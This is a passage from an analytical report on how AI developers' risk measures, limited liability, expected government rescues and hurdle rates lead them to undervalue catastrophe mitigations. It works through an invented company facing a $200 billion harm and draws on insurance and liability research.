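A careful estimate can still vanish from the report that executives read. Many financial firms summarise their exposure as a value at risk, the loss that they expect not to exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. Formally, the value at risk at confidence level q is the smallest amount L for which

P(loss ≤ L) ≥ q

European insurers must meet a standard of this type. Trout explains that they must hold enough capital to survive all reasonably foreseeable risks over one year with 99.5% confidence, which should limit insolvency to about once in 200 years. The rule doesn't apply to AI developers, but a developer that used it in its own risk report would miss the invented harm completely. The harm has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, or once in 250 years on average. The probability of no loss in a year is therefore 99.6%, so L is zero at both 99% and 99.5% confidence.

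The table shows what different measures would register, if the $200 billion harm were the only danger and everyone's losses counted.

| Measure | Without the mitigation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One-year loss limit at 99% | $0 | $0 |
| One-year loss limit at 99.5% | $0 | $0 |
| Ten-year loss limit at 99% | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $80 billion | $40 billion |
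| Expected loss per year | $800 million | $400 million |

Over ten years, the chance of the harm is about 3.9%, so a loss limit set at 1% captures it. But the limit depends only on whether the probability exceeds 1%. With the mitigation the chance is still 2.0%, so the reported figure doesn't change and the $400 million seems to have bought nothing. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, does fall by half. Under the company's own accounting, the event is even further below the yearly 1% threshold, because the 40% return probability cuts the yearly chance of paying to 0.16%, or once in 625 years.

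Separate reports can hide a risk that a combined one would show. If a developer faced three independent dangers, each with a 0.4% yearly chance, the chance of at least one occurring in a year would be about 1.2%. The 99th-percentile loss for the whole company would then be catastrophic, but three departments each reporting that figure for one danger would all report a loss of zero.

Loss limits are suitable for deciding how much capital a firm should hold for bad years short of the very worst, which is what regulators use them for. But to decide whether a mitigation is worth buying, a company needs to know the whole expected loss, including the part from losses beyond the limit.

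### Rounding small chances to zero

Managers can also dismiss a rare event without using any formula. Ballesteros and Kunreuther describe a threshold rule in which a manager ignores any event that seems less likely than a threshold of concern, such as a 1% chance next year, however large its consequences. An event with a 0.4% chance falls below that threshold, so on paper the hypothetical mitigation would save nothing and lose its full $400 million cost.

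According to Kunreuther and colleagues' 2001 review, chemical companies before 1984 thought a major accident so unlikely that they ignored the possibility. That year, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The review also covers an experiment by Huber, Wider and Huber on risky managerial decisions, in which only 22% of participants asked for information about probabilities. The researchers gave another group precise probabilities, and fewer than 20% of those participants mentioned probability when they explained their reasoning aloud. These were laboratory decisions, and a standard form in a company's risk department would at least include a field for the probability.

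Many people hardly notice the size of a small probability. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, by Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, reports an insurance experiment with large sums of money and very small chances of loss. Many participants would pay nothing for cover, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When participants did not know the exact odds, a thousandfold increase in the probability had almost no effect on what they would pay. Worry affected what they would pay much more than the odds they believed they faced. A company's decision to fund a mitigation could likewise depend more on which decision-makers are worried than on whether the risk is 0.4% or 0.0004%.

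Companies can correct for this by stating a risk over a longer period, which makes it easier to take seriously. Kunreuther and colleagues report that managers considering earthquake protection for a plant with a 25-year life pay more attention to a 1-in-4 chance over those 25 years than to a 1-in-100 chance each year, although the two are about equal. Comparison also helps. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) found that laypeople needed fairly rich context to tell apart small probabilities of chemical plant accidents.

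A company can also ignore the odds when deciding what deserves a review. One oil company in Ballesteros and Kunreuther's interviews sends any possible loss of $100 million to regional leaders, and anything that could plausibly kill someone to top leadership. Under that rule, the hypothetical harm would go to top leadership even with a probability of 0.4%.

Some evidence suggests that firms neglect rare disasters less than individuals do. *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2011) examined 1,808 large American companies and found that 59% had bought terrorism insurance in addition to ordinary property cover. A 10% rise in price reduced the amount of terrorism cover by only 2.4%, compared with 2.9% for property cover. If managers thought terrorism would never happen to them, a higher price should have reduced demand more sharply, as it does among homeowners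 who insure against hurricanes. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, an online experiment on hurricane insurance, 63% of participants made choices consistent with the standard economic theory of rational decisions under risk.

These results are a good reason not to assume that every company rounds down, but they come from easier conditions than an AI developer faces. People in the hurricane experiment were told the probability and the loss. The terrorism data date from 2007, six years after the 11 September attacks, and concern federally subsidised insurance for the buyers' own property. Before the attacks, insurers thought a terrorist loss so improbable that they included it in ordinary policies without pricing the risk. Trout's literature survey similarly finds that older firms, in industries that have already had catastrophes, tend to manage them better. AI is a young industry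 without that experience.

### Why past losses understate the average

Severity is as hard to estimate as frequency. In many fields, a few extreme events account for much of the total loss. Statisticians say that such losses have a heavy tail, and the average of a short record is then usually too low. Suppose that 1,000 incidents in an industry cost the following amounts:

| Cost of one incident | Number of incidents | Total cost |
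|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 900 | $900 million |
| $10 million | 90 | $900 million |
| $100 million | 9 | $900 million |
| $1 billion | 1 | $1 billion |

The total is $3.7 billion, so the true average is $3.7 million. If a company has recorded 50 incidents from this industry, there is a 61% chance that none of them cost $100 million or more. The average of such a record is about $1.8 million, less than half the true figure. The company's arithmetic is correct, but it has not yet had the losses that make up half the total. A company whose 50 incidents included the $1 billion one would overestimate the average, at more than $20 million.

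Rare catastrophes make it even harder to estimate the average cost of an incident from past records. If one incident in 100,000 cost $200 billion, it would add $2 million to the true average, more than the average loss in most companies' records. The chance of finding it among 50 past incidents is 0.05%. Analysts can fit a curve to the larger losses and extend it beyond anything on record, which is better than stopping at the worst loss so far. But the result depends heavily on a few extreme observations, and analysts must assume that the unseen disaster would come from the same process as ordinary incidents.

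A company's record can look good before a disaster, as the insurer AIG's did. Its financial products unit had 0.4% of the company's employees and earned 17% of its operating income, with a portfolio of $1.6 trillion in insured products. In 2007, the unit's head called the portfolio "money-good", meaning he expected to be paid in full. AIG lost $99 billion in 2008.

### Vivid risks and invented precision

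People can also overestimate a rare danger, especially just after it has struck. After September 2001, most insurers refused to cover terrorism, a risk they had never priced before, according to Kunreuther's presentation. The danger had probably changed much less than their view of it. Ballesteros and Kunreuther found that many companies adopted major preventive measures only after a severe disaster, and they warn that managers may then spend on protection that a systematic analysis would not support. One technology company spent $400 million on equipment and redesign at its Japanese plants after the 2011 earthquake stopped all seven of its production lines. The spending may have been justified, but the plants were already in an earthquake zone before 2011.

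Favourable wording can also distort estimates of benefits. Kunreuther and colleagues' 2001 review describes an experiment in which one group valued airport safety equipment that was certain to save 150 lives, while other groups valued equipment that would save between 85% and 98% of them. The groups given proportions above 90% valued the equipment more highly than the group told it would save all 150, perhaps because "98%" sounds like a very good score. A safety team that reports stopping 98% of attacks could benefit from the same effect.

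An analyst who has to supply a probability can choose one that gives the desired answer. If the mitigation again halves the risk, a yearly chance of harm of 0.04% instead of 0.4% means the company saves $16 million a year, which would justify spending about $80 million at its 15% hurdle rate. A chance of 4% means it saves $1.6 billion a year, which would justify spending about $8 billion. No record could refute either probability. Kunreuther's slides describe the temptation as "Find your favorite expert to support your position."

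Ballesteros and Kunreuther object to turning unpredictable shocks into probability distributions, which they call the "riskification" of uncertainty. They think it gives managers a false sense of control, and they found that flexible companies coped best. This is a good objection to a single confident figure. But a company that leaves the probability blank still has to approve or reject the mitigation, and the blank counts as zero. It would be more honest to report a range and, as UK officials do, a switching value, which here is the probability at which the mitigation breaks even. If the mitigation halves the risk, the company's switching value is a yearly chance of about 0.2% without the mitigation. Executives can then argue about whether the chance is above or below that, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

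### Estimating losses from imagined attacks

The US government already makes companies estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002, the federal government pays most of the insured losses above a threshold after a terrorist attack. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose adapting the program's annual data call to AI.

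The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes and publishes one detailed scenario each year. Insurers then estimate what they would have to pay under their policies and how the loss would be split between themselves, other insurers and the government. A contractor combines and anonymises the answers. Insurers with at least $10 million in premiums from the relevant types of cover have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

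The scenarios are specific. One specified the street corner in Atlanta where a car bomb would spread radioactive caesium, as well as the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider, and service returns within 168 hours. Losses in a modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion, so the $200 billion in the invented example is not outlandish for a disaster.

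An AI version would ask insurers to estimate the cost of events such as an engineered virus or a failure of financial systems. Carpenter and his co-authors argue that insurers have practice at this kind of estimate and that the losses would resemble those they already model, whatever part AI played. The whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. Repeating the exercise would also build skill. The Treasury has run eleven data calls for the terrorism programme, and the scenarios have become more sophisticated.

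The data call supplies only part of what an AI developer needs. It asks how much a given attack would cost, not how likely the attack is, and the programme does not charge insurers according to risk. It also counts losses that insurance covers, such as property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, so deaths and illness among people without a relevant policy may be missing. *Dark Speculation* goes further and would have underwriters assign a probability as well as a loss to each scenario. The expected yearly loss would then be a sum over all the scenarios:

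Expected loss = λ₁ × m₁ + λ₂ × m₂ + … + λₙ × mₙ

λ is the expected number of times a scenario happens in a year, and m is its average loss. The model divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on history alone includes only the first group. Each round of scenario writing moves some events out of the unimagined group, so the sum gains terms that were previously counted as zero. In the invented example, history alone gives an expected loss of zero, and one scenario with λ of 0.4% and m of $200 billion adds $800 million a year.

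The proposal sensibly separates the people who write the scenarios from the people who price them, because a detailed story feels more likely to its writer even though each added detail makes it less likely to happen exactly as told. Carpenter and his co-authors expect the underwriters to calm exaggerated fears as well as expose neglected dangers. That is still a prediction, and underwriters have no AI catastrophes to learn from either.

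AI disasters might also spread across borders or set off one another, which a scenario about one city cannot capture. Carpenter and his co-authors reply that people thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001 and that a thriving market now exists. That comparison gives some hope that insurers could estimate AI losses, but less that they could bear them, since the government still takes most of the extreme losses from terrorism. An AI data call looks like an inexpensive and useful source of figures for m, but a developer would still have to choose among the imperfect methods now available for estimating λ.

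Investors get even less information. Semafor's column is a satirical list of the risk factors that Anthropic and OpenAI might print in the documents for their public share offerings, and despite its title, it puts no price on the end of the world. In one of the risk factors, the board's "Calamity Calibration Committee" is still assessing how likely the end of the world is. The joke works because a company can describe a danger to investors without giving its probability or cost. An investor who tried to price extinction also couldn't use the invented company's 40% return probability, since no court would be left to award damages. The only loss to enter would be the value of the shares, however many people died.

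## What owners can lose: limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Suppose everyone agrees on the odds and size of the harm, and a court orders the invented company to pay for all $200 billion of it. The company is worth only about $40 billion, so it would go bankrupt and the victims would share what remained. Shareholders would lose their shares, but limited liability would protect their other assets, such as houses and savings.

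Economists have defended limited liability on several grounds, which Akey and Appel (2021) review in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, a study of industrial pollution. Shareholders who can lose only their investment don't need to watch managers so closely, and they can safely spread their money over many companies. This makes it easier for companies to raise capital. But a company may then be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it may owe, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it.

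### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how an injurer behaves when a possible accident would cost more than the injurer owns. The main case assumes strict liability, under which injurers pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless. A company that cares only about its average result then chooses the amount of care, x, that minimises

x + p(x) × min(H, W)

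The company minimises x + p(x) × min(H, W), where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, H is the harm, W is the owners' stake, and min(H, W) is the smaller of H and W. The chance of an accident falls as the company spends more on care, but each extra dollar lowers it by less. Society would want the company to minimise x + p(x) × H. The two sums are the same as long as the owners' stake covers the harm. Once H exceeds W, a larger harm doesn't lead the company to take more care. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

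Suppose the $200 billion harm has a 4% chance of happening over ten years if the company takes no care, and that every $1 billion spent on care divides the chance by e, about 2.72. The first billion lowers it to about 1.5% and the second to about 0.5%. Suppose also that the company always has to answer for the harm, which leaves out the 40% return probability for now. The company keeps spending until another dollar of care would save its owners less than a dollar of expected loss. With all amounts in billions of dollars, it spends x = ln(0.04 × min(H, W)) on care, or nothing if that is negative.

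| Owners' stake | Spending on care | Ten-year chance that remains | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion or less | nothing | 4% | $8 billion |
| $40 billion | $0.47 billion | 2.5% | $5 billion |
| $100 billion | $1.39 billion | 1% | $2 billion |
| $200 billion or more | $2.08 billion | 0.5% | $1 billion |

The first dollar spent on care saves owners with $25 billion at stake exactly one dollar, and saves owners with less at stake less than that, so neither group spends anything. The company with $40 billion at stake spends less than a quarter of what would be best for everyone. Compared with that best level, it saves about $1.6 billion on care, but the expected harm is $4 billion higher.

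The cap also affects which kinds of mitigation the company buys. An emergency response plan might cut an accident's harm from $200 billion to $100 billion without changing its probability. The owners of a $40 billion company would lose everything in either case, so the plan is worth nothing to them. They may even prefer the more dangerous of two designs. If the first has a 1% chance of causing $40 billion of harm and the second has a 0.5% chance of causing $200 billion, society's expected loss is $400 million from the first and $1 billion from the second. The owners' expected loss is $400 million from the first but only $200 million from the second, so they choose the second.

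Shavell points out that a judgment-proof company may also take on activities that it should avoid. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The company with $40 billion at stake expects its product to cost it about $1.47 billion ($0.47 billion for care plus $1 billion in expected losses), so it would launch a product that earned $2 billion. But the care and the expected harm together cost society $5.47 billion, so the product would do more harm than good unless customers gained a lot from it.

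The company has little reason to fix this by buying insurance. If it bought $200 billion of cover, four-fifths of the premium would pay for damage that its owners would not have borne. Shavell shows that an injurer indifferent to risk would buy no cover, and even a cautious one would buy none if its assets were small enough.

Under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than the law demands, the cap does less to weaken the incentive to be careful. Taking the required care removes the liability entirely, as well as making an accident less likely. If the court required the ideal $2.08 billion of care, a stake of about $74 billion would be enough to make complying cheaper than risking bankruptcy, even though the harm would be nearly three times as large. The company with $40 billion at stake would still find it cheaper to be negligent. The result also depends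 on courts knowing how much care is ideal, which nobody yet knows for the most advanced AI.

### When limited assets lead to more care

Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the money available to pay victims. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, assumed instead that care costs money, and found that an injurer who might go bankrupt can take either too little care or too much. Greater wealth does not always lead to greater care in this model.

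The prospect of bankruptcy can lead a company to spend too much on safety, because victims cannot collect money that the company has already spent on care. If an accident has a 50% chance of happening and would bankrupt the company, a dollar of care costs its owners only about 50 cents on average, because half of the time they would have lost that dollar anyway. Suppose a small firm has $3.9 million, and an accident would cause $4 million of harm and has a 50% chance of happening without care. If each $1 million of care divides that chance by e (about 2.7), spending about $693,000 would minimise the combined cost of care and expected harm, but the firm would spend about $734,000.

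For very rare events, the subsidy almost disappears. The company with $40 billion at stake faces a remaining risk of about 2.5%, so a dollar of care costs its owners about 97.5 cents. This raises its spending from about $470 million to about $483 million, still far below $2.08 billion. Trout agrees that the subsidy cannot offset the judgment-proof problem for rare catastrophes, and adds that it applies only to care that makes an accident less likely, not less severe.

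### How companies responded to liability

If owners care only about what they can lose, companies can be expected to keep dangerous work away from their valuable assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in industries whose workers fall ill many years after exposure to a hazard. The delay gives a company time to move the work elsewhere, and a small firm can close before the claims arrive. They examined how many small corporations entered risky industries after liability rules changed in the early 1970s. The rule changes were associated with substantial changes in the rate of entry, and they took this as a sign that larger companies were shedding hazardous work.

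Later research casts some doubt on that reading. When an industry's liability increases, new firms can enter it for ordinary market reasons, even if all of them could pay for their accidents, so a rise in their number does not prove that any firm is trying to escape liability. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared toxic spills and leaks across US states and over time as the states changed their pollution laws. Strict liability made these releases rarer and less severe, which suggests that the threat of paying damages makes many companies more careful. Small firms, partly sheltered by their limited assets, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

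A large company can also create a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns, to do the dangerous work with little money of its own. In a research grant summary, Rausser described large firms that suddenly moved hazardous processes into such subsidiaries, or began buying the product from outside suppliers, after lawmakers made them liable for accidents. These subsidiaries and suppliers typically had too little capital and expected to go bankrupt if an accident happened.

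Akey and Appel could measure the effect better because a court ruling changed the rules for only some plants. The American Superfund law lets the EPA make companies pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleaning up one of the worst sites costs $43 million on average, and much more at the largest. Before 1998, appeals courts in some parts of the country made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere did so only if the parent had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that normal supervision of a subsidiary does not make a parent liable. The ruling gave new protection to the parents of about half of the plants in the sample and changed little for the rest.

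Akey and Appel followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants from the two groups that had the same parent and used the same chemicals, which rules out many other explanations for a difference. In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to cut pollution. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so the extra waste seems to have come from less care rather than more production.

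The changes occurred mainly in subsidiaries with weaker finances, as Shavell's theory predicts, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Investors also noticed the benefit, and shares in the most exposed parent companies rose about 1% more than expected around the time of the Supreme Court argument.

The effect is real but modest. Most plants did not abandon their pollution controls when their parent companies became safer from lawsuits. Other laws still regulated waste at working plants and may have limited the increase in pollution. Akey and Appel also list studies that found no sign of troubled companies taking bigger risks when the losses would fall on others. One of these, *Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2010), examined how companies reacted when scientists discovered that substances their workers had been exposed to were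 carcinogenic. Companies with weak balance sheets were especially likely to try to grow, even though the simple theory suggests that they had the least to lose from letting things go wrong.

These studies also concern pollution that builds up over years, whereas an AI catastrophe could happen once and without warning. They do show that victims often go unpaid. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Assarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of its claims.

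### Developers' assets against a $20 billion claim

Whether this applies to AI developers depends on how much they own. Trout tested in 2025 which of them would go bankrupt if they suddenly owed $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a market value above $1 trillion. The start-ups looked much weaker. Investors valued Mistral at about $6 billion, Scale AI at about $13 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. Most of their assets, such as algorithms, brands and the knowledge of staff who could leave for a competitor, were hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Trout thought a $20 billion liability could plausibly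 bankrupt these companies, though Anthropic might be able to raise more money. OpenAI, valued at $300 billion, was also doubtful because it was losing billions of dollars a year and did not have the cash to pay. xAI looked safer because it had a large supercomputer and Elon Musk's backing, although limited liability means Musk could leave the victims unpaid.

Trout concluded that other problems, such as the race for market share, mattered more in this industry than the judgment-proof problem. This contradicted Trout's earlier work. It also weakens the usual argument for making developers buy insurance, so one would not expect Trout, an insurer's employee, to favour this conclusion. Trout still supports compulsory insurance for other reasons.

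The valuations in Trout's analysis are now far out of date. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Its offering price implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, 25 times the figure that Trout used. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, having already lowered its target.

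Anthropic also has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) put the company's cash at $131 billion in October, before it listed. The listing and a private sale of shares then raised $119.5 billion, though the company may not have received all of it, because existing shareholders were selling some of the shares and would keep the proceeds (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Even without the new money, Anthropic could pay $20 billion from its cash more than six times over, so it would no longer be a doubtful case in Trout's test.

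The owners of a developer worth $1.5 trillion would lose about 13% of their investment if they had to cover the invented $200 billion harm. That is also enough for them to choose the full $2.08 billion of care in the worked example. Limited liability is therefore a weak explanation for why the largest developers would spend too little on preventing a harm of that size, but it remains a strong one for small developers. The owners of a start-up worth $6 billion could lose only 3% of that amount, and they would spend nothing on care in the example.

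Market value measures the owners' incentive better than cash does, because it includes the future profits they would lose in a bankruptcy. Trout criticises the standard model for ignoring those profits, and counting the whole market value answers much of that criticism. But market value overstates what victims could collect. Anthropic's value rests largely on profits it has not yet earned, and a catastrophe could destroy those profits by driving away customers or prompting regulators to shut the company down. Anthropic had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, so in a bankruptcy its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever remained.

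Damages can have little effect on owners' incentives even when a company is very valuable. If a disaster alone wiped out nearly all of a developer's value, having to pay the victims as well would cost the owners almost nothing more. They would still have a strong financial reason to avoid the disaster, but almost no extra reason to avoid one ten times as bad.

The results for the largest companies also assume that the parent would pay. A company worth $2 trillion could develop or sell its riskiest models through a subsidiary worth $20 billion. If courts applied the rules they have used for polluting subsidiaries since the *Bestfoods* ruling, victims could collect from the parent only if it had run the risky operation itself or abused the corporate form. Otherwise, the subsidiary's worth would cap what victims could collect, and in the worked example a $20 billion cap leads to no spending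 on care. This is the extreme case, because the parent would still risk its reputation and the profits it expected from the subsidiary.

Trout has another reason to doubt that the cap matters much. Suppose the law required OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout doubts that their chief executives, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, would behave much differently. This is an intuition about two unusual people, but it is consistent with the modest effects that Akey and Appel measured. Removing the cap might improve a developer's decisions a little without making them good.

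### Harms larger than any developer

Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, not because it is the most damage that AI could do. The trade magazine *Insurance Business* reported that Anthropic had warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Insurance had not fully covered the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

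The owners of a developer worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most $1.5 trillion, which equals the loss from 150,000 deaths at $10 million a life. Covid-19 killed about a million Americans, a loss of about $10 trillion at the same value per life. If an engineered virus did as much damage, the harm would be nearly seven times the developer's value. The owners would have only 15% of the harm at stake, compared with 20% for the invented company's owners in the $200 billion harm.

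In the worked example, if the harm were $10 trillion and the other assumptions stayed the same, the best amount to spend on care would be about $6 billion. A developer with $1.5 trillion at stake would spend only about $4.1 billion, leaving the chance of the disaster nearly seven times as high as it would be at $6 billion. Enormous companies therefore have good incentives to prevent large disasters, but poor incentives to prevent those whose harm far exceeds what the companies can lose.

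Human extinction is the extreme case. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. At $10 million each, the lives of Americans alone would be worth about $3.4 quadrillion, more than 2,000 times the company's value. Even a company with enough money to cover that loss would not have to pay, because no court would be left to award damages. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, called this an extreme judgment-proof problem and noted that governments are judgment-proof against extinction too.

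The owners and managers would die as well, which gives them a reason to be careful that does not appear on a balance sheet, but this reason is weaker than it sounds. Valuing the lives of 10,000 employees and major shareholders at $10 million each would add $100 billion to a developer's stake, still a tiny fraction of the harm. Each person's own death is also only a tiny part of the total harm, so someone who stands to gain a fortune might accept a risk that the public would reject.

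Some investors would also lose more than their shares in the developer. Limited liability encourages people to spread their money across the economy, and a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money if a catastrophe ruined the other companies. Such a fund should want developers to be more careful than is worthwhile for the developers alone. But an analyst calculating a mitigation's net present value for the developer normally counts only the developer's losses, and the fund would have to persuade the company to count losses elsewhere.

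Some developers are legally required to consider more than their shareholders' losses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board. This structure legally allows directors to spend more on safety than the owners' stake would justify. But the duty to balance interests does not specify how much profit the company should give up to prevent a given harm to strangers. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and regards the trust as a good governance body but not a safety body.

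### The prospect of a government rescue

Owners can have even less at stake than the value of their company if they expect the government to rescue it. Trout argued in the 2024 paper that a government cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help. Before a disaster, the government wants companies to expect no rescue so that they are careful. After a disaster, letting the industry collapse would add to the damage, so the government has a reason to break its promise. Companies can foresee this and act as if they have free insurance. This is a form of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will pay for the loss.

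Suppose the owners of the $40 billion company think there is a 50% chance that the government would save half of their investment after the disaster. Their expected loss if the disaster happens falls from $40 billion to $30 billion. In the worked example, they would cut their spending on care from about $470 million to about $180 million. If they were certain of the rescue, they would have only $20 billion at stake and would spend nothing.

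The prospect of a government rescue can weaken owners' incentive to prevent a catastrophe if the rescue would leave shareholders with something, or if the government would pay for victims' relief without recovering the cost from the company. A government could avoid the first problem by keeping a developer's data centres and services running while letting its shares become worthless.

Growth can therefore either strengthen or weaken the owners' incentive to prevent a catastrophe. A developer worth $1.5 trillion has more to lose than one worth $40 billion, but its failure would also hurt more customers, lenders and suppliers, which could make a government more likely to rescue it. Commitments of $800 billion to buy computing would give many other businesses an interest in its survival. A government might still find it hard to rescue the shareholders of a company whose product had just killed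 thousands of people, and could instead hand its equipment to a competitor. Nobody has seen how a government would treat an AI developer after a catastrophe, so the owners' decisions today depend on what they expect it to do.

### The cap in the invented company's accounts

The invented company's analysts had reduced the yearly saving from $400 million to $160 million, because the harm comes back to the company only 40% of the time. They must now replace the $200 billion harm with the $40 billion that the owners can lose:

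0.4 × 0.2% × $40 billion = $32 million a year

The $40 billion cap has to be applied before averaging. The company pays nothing 60% of the time and loses all $40 billion the other 40%, so its expected loss from the disaster is $16 billion. The owners therefore count 8 cents of each dollar of harm. An analyst who averages first would get an expected payment of $80 billion (40% of $200 billion), reduce it to the $40 billion cap, and calculate a saving of $80 million a year, which is two and a half times too much.

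Saving $32 million a year for ten years is worth about $273 million at a 3% discount rate. The mitigation costs $400 million, so the company would lose about $127 million on it. Without the cap, the company would gain $960 million. The gain to society is about $3.01 billion. With the cap, the company rejects the project even at the discount rate a government would use.

The decision depends on how much the company is worth. The mitigation would break even at 3% with a stake of about $59 billion. With $400 billion at stake, the owners could cover the whole harm, so the cap would not bind. The yearly saving would return to $160 million, worth about $1.36 billion over ten years, and the project would pass. If the harm were $2 trillion instead of $200 billion, the cap would bind on the $400 billion company too, and its owners would count the same 8 cents of each dollar.

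## The return that companies demand: hurdle rates

The company's savings were worth $273 million at 3%, a discount rate that governments use for public projects. Companies demand a much higher return. The invented company's hurdle rate is 15%, and at that rate the same savings are worth only about $161 million. Economists have surveyed companies about their hurdle rates for decades, and the average is close to 15%. That is well above the return investors seem to require, which raises the question of whether it makes sense even for ordinary projects.

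### From the cost of capital to a hurdle rate

A company gets its money from lenders and shareholders, and both expect a return. Finance textbooks combine the two expectations into a weighted average cost of capital:

cost of capital = w × (1 − τ) × r_debt + (1 − w) × r_equity

Here w is the share of the funding that is debt, τ is the tax rate, and the two r terms are the returns that lenders and shareholders expect. The tax rate appears because companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profits. A company that borrows a fifth of its funding at 5%, pays 25% tax and has shareholders who expect 9% has a cost of capital of about 8%.

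Textbooks advise companies to use their cost of capital as the hurdle rate. As Gormsen and Huber (2025) explain in *Corporate Discount Rates*, shareholders could put their money into another investment with the same risk, so a project makes them richer only if it returns more than that alternative. A company with an 8% cost of capital and a 15% hurdle rate turns down projects returning 10% or 12% that would have benefited its owners. The advice applies only to projects about as risky as the company's existing business. A project with a different level of risk should have its own rate.

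To work out what shareholders expect, most companies use the capital asset pricing model, including 83% of the organisations in a survey that the Association for Financial Professionals summarised in AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026). Its formula is:

expected return = riskless rate + β × market premium

The riskless rate is what a safe government bond pays, and the market premium is the extra return investors expect from shares in general. β measures how strongly an investment rises and falls with the market. If the riskless rate and the premium are both 4%, an investment with a β of 1 should return 8%. An investment whose results are unrelated to the market has a β of 0 and should return 4%, however uncertain it is, because investors can spread that kind of risk over many holdings. An investment that pays best when the market falls has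 a negative β, and investors will accept less than 4% from it.

### What companies report

In autumn 1990 the economists James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed chief executives of Fortune 1,000 companies. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995) reported an average hurdle rate of 12.2% after inflation. That was clearly higher than the average return shareholders had earned over the previous half-century, and much higher than the return on debt. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011) calculated in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* that the average was nearly 18% before adjusting for inflation, which people then expected to be about 5%. A few very high answers raised that average, and the median was about 15.5%.

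Those three researchers ran their own survey in October 2003, writing to 4,600 chief financial officers of American companies, of whom 127 replied. The response rate was under 3%, which is a weakness, but the researchers knew who most of the respondents were, so they could estimate those companies' cost of capital from market data and compare it with their hurdle rates. The best-known analysis of the replies, *Why do firms use high discount rates?* by Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), found that hurdle rates averaged twice the cost of capital. *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?* (Love, 2017) gives the average hurdle rate as 15% and the average cost of capital as about 8%. The size of the gap depends on how one estimates the cost of capital, and an earlier analysis of the same survey, *Corporate Investment Decision Practices And the Hurdle Rate Premium Puzzle* by Meier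 and Tarhan, put it at five percentage points.

*Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (Mante, 2017), a digest of the 2016 study, reports that about 74% of respondents said the rate they gave was their cost of capital. Many companies that thought they were following the textbook evidently were not, which is a reason for caution about the AFP survey. In that survey, 62% of organisations said they used their cost of capital as the hurdle rate and only 38% said they set it higher. *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining*, by Barry, Carlin and colleagues, draws on surveys in which nearly 80% of chief financial officers reported an elevated rate.

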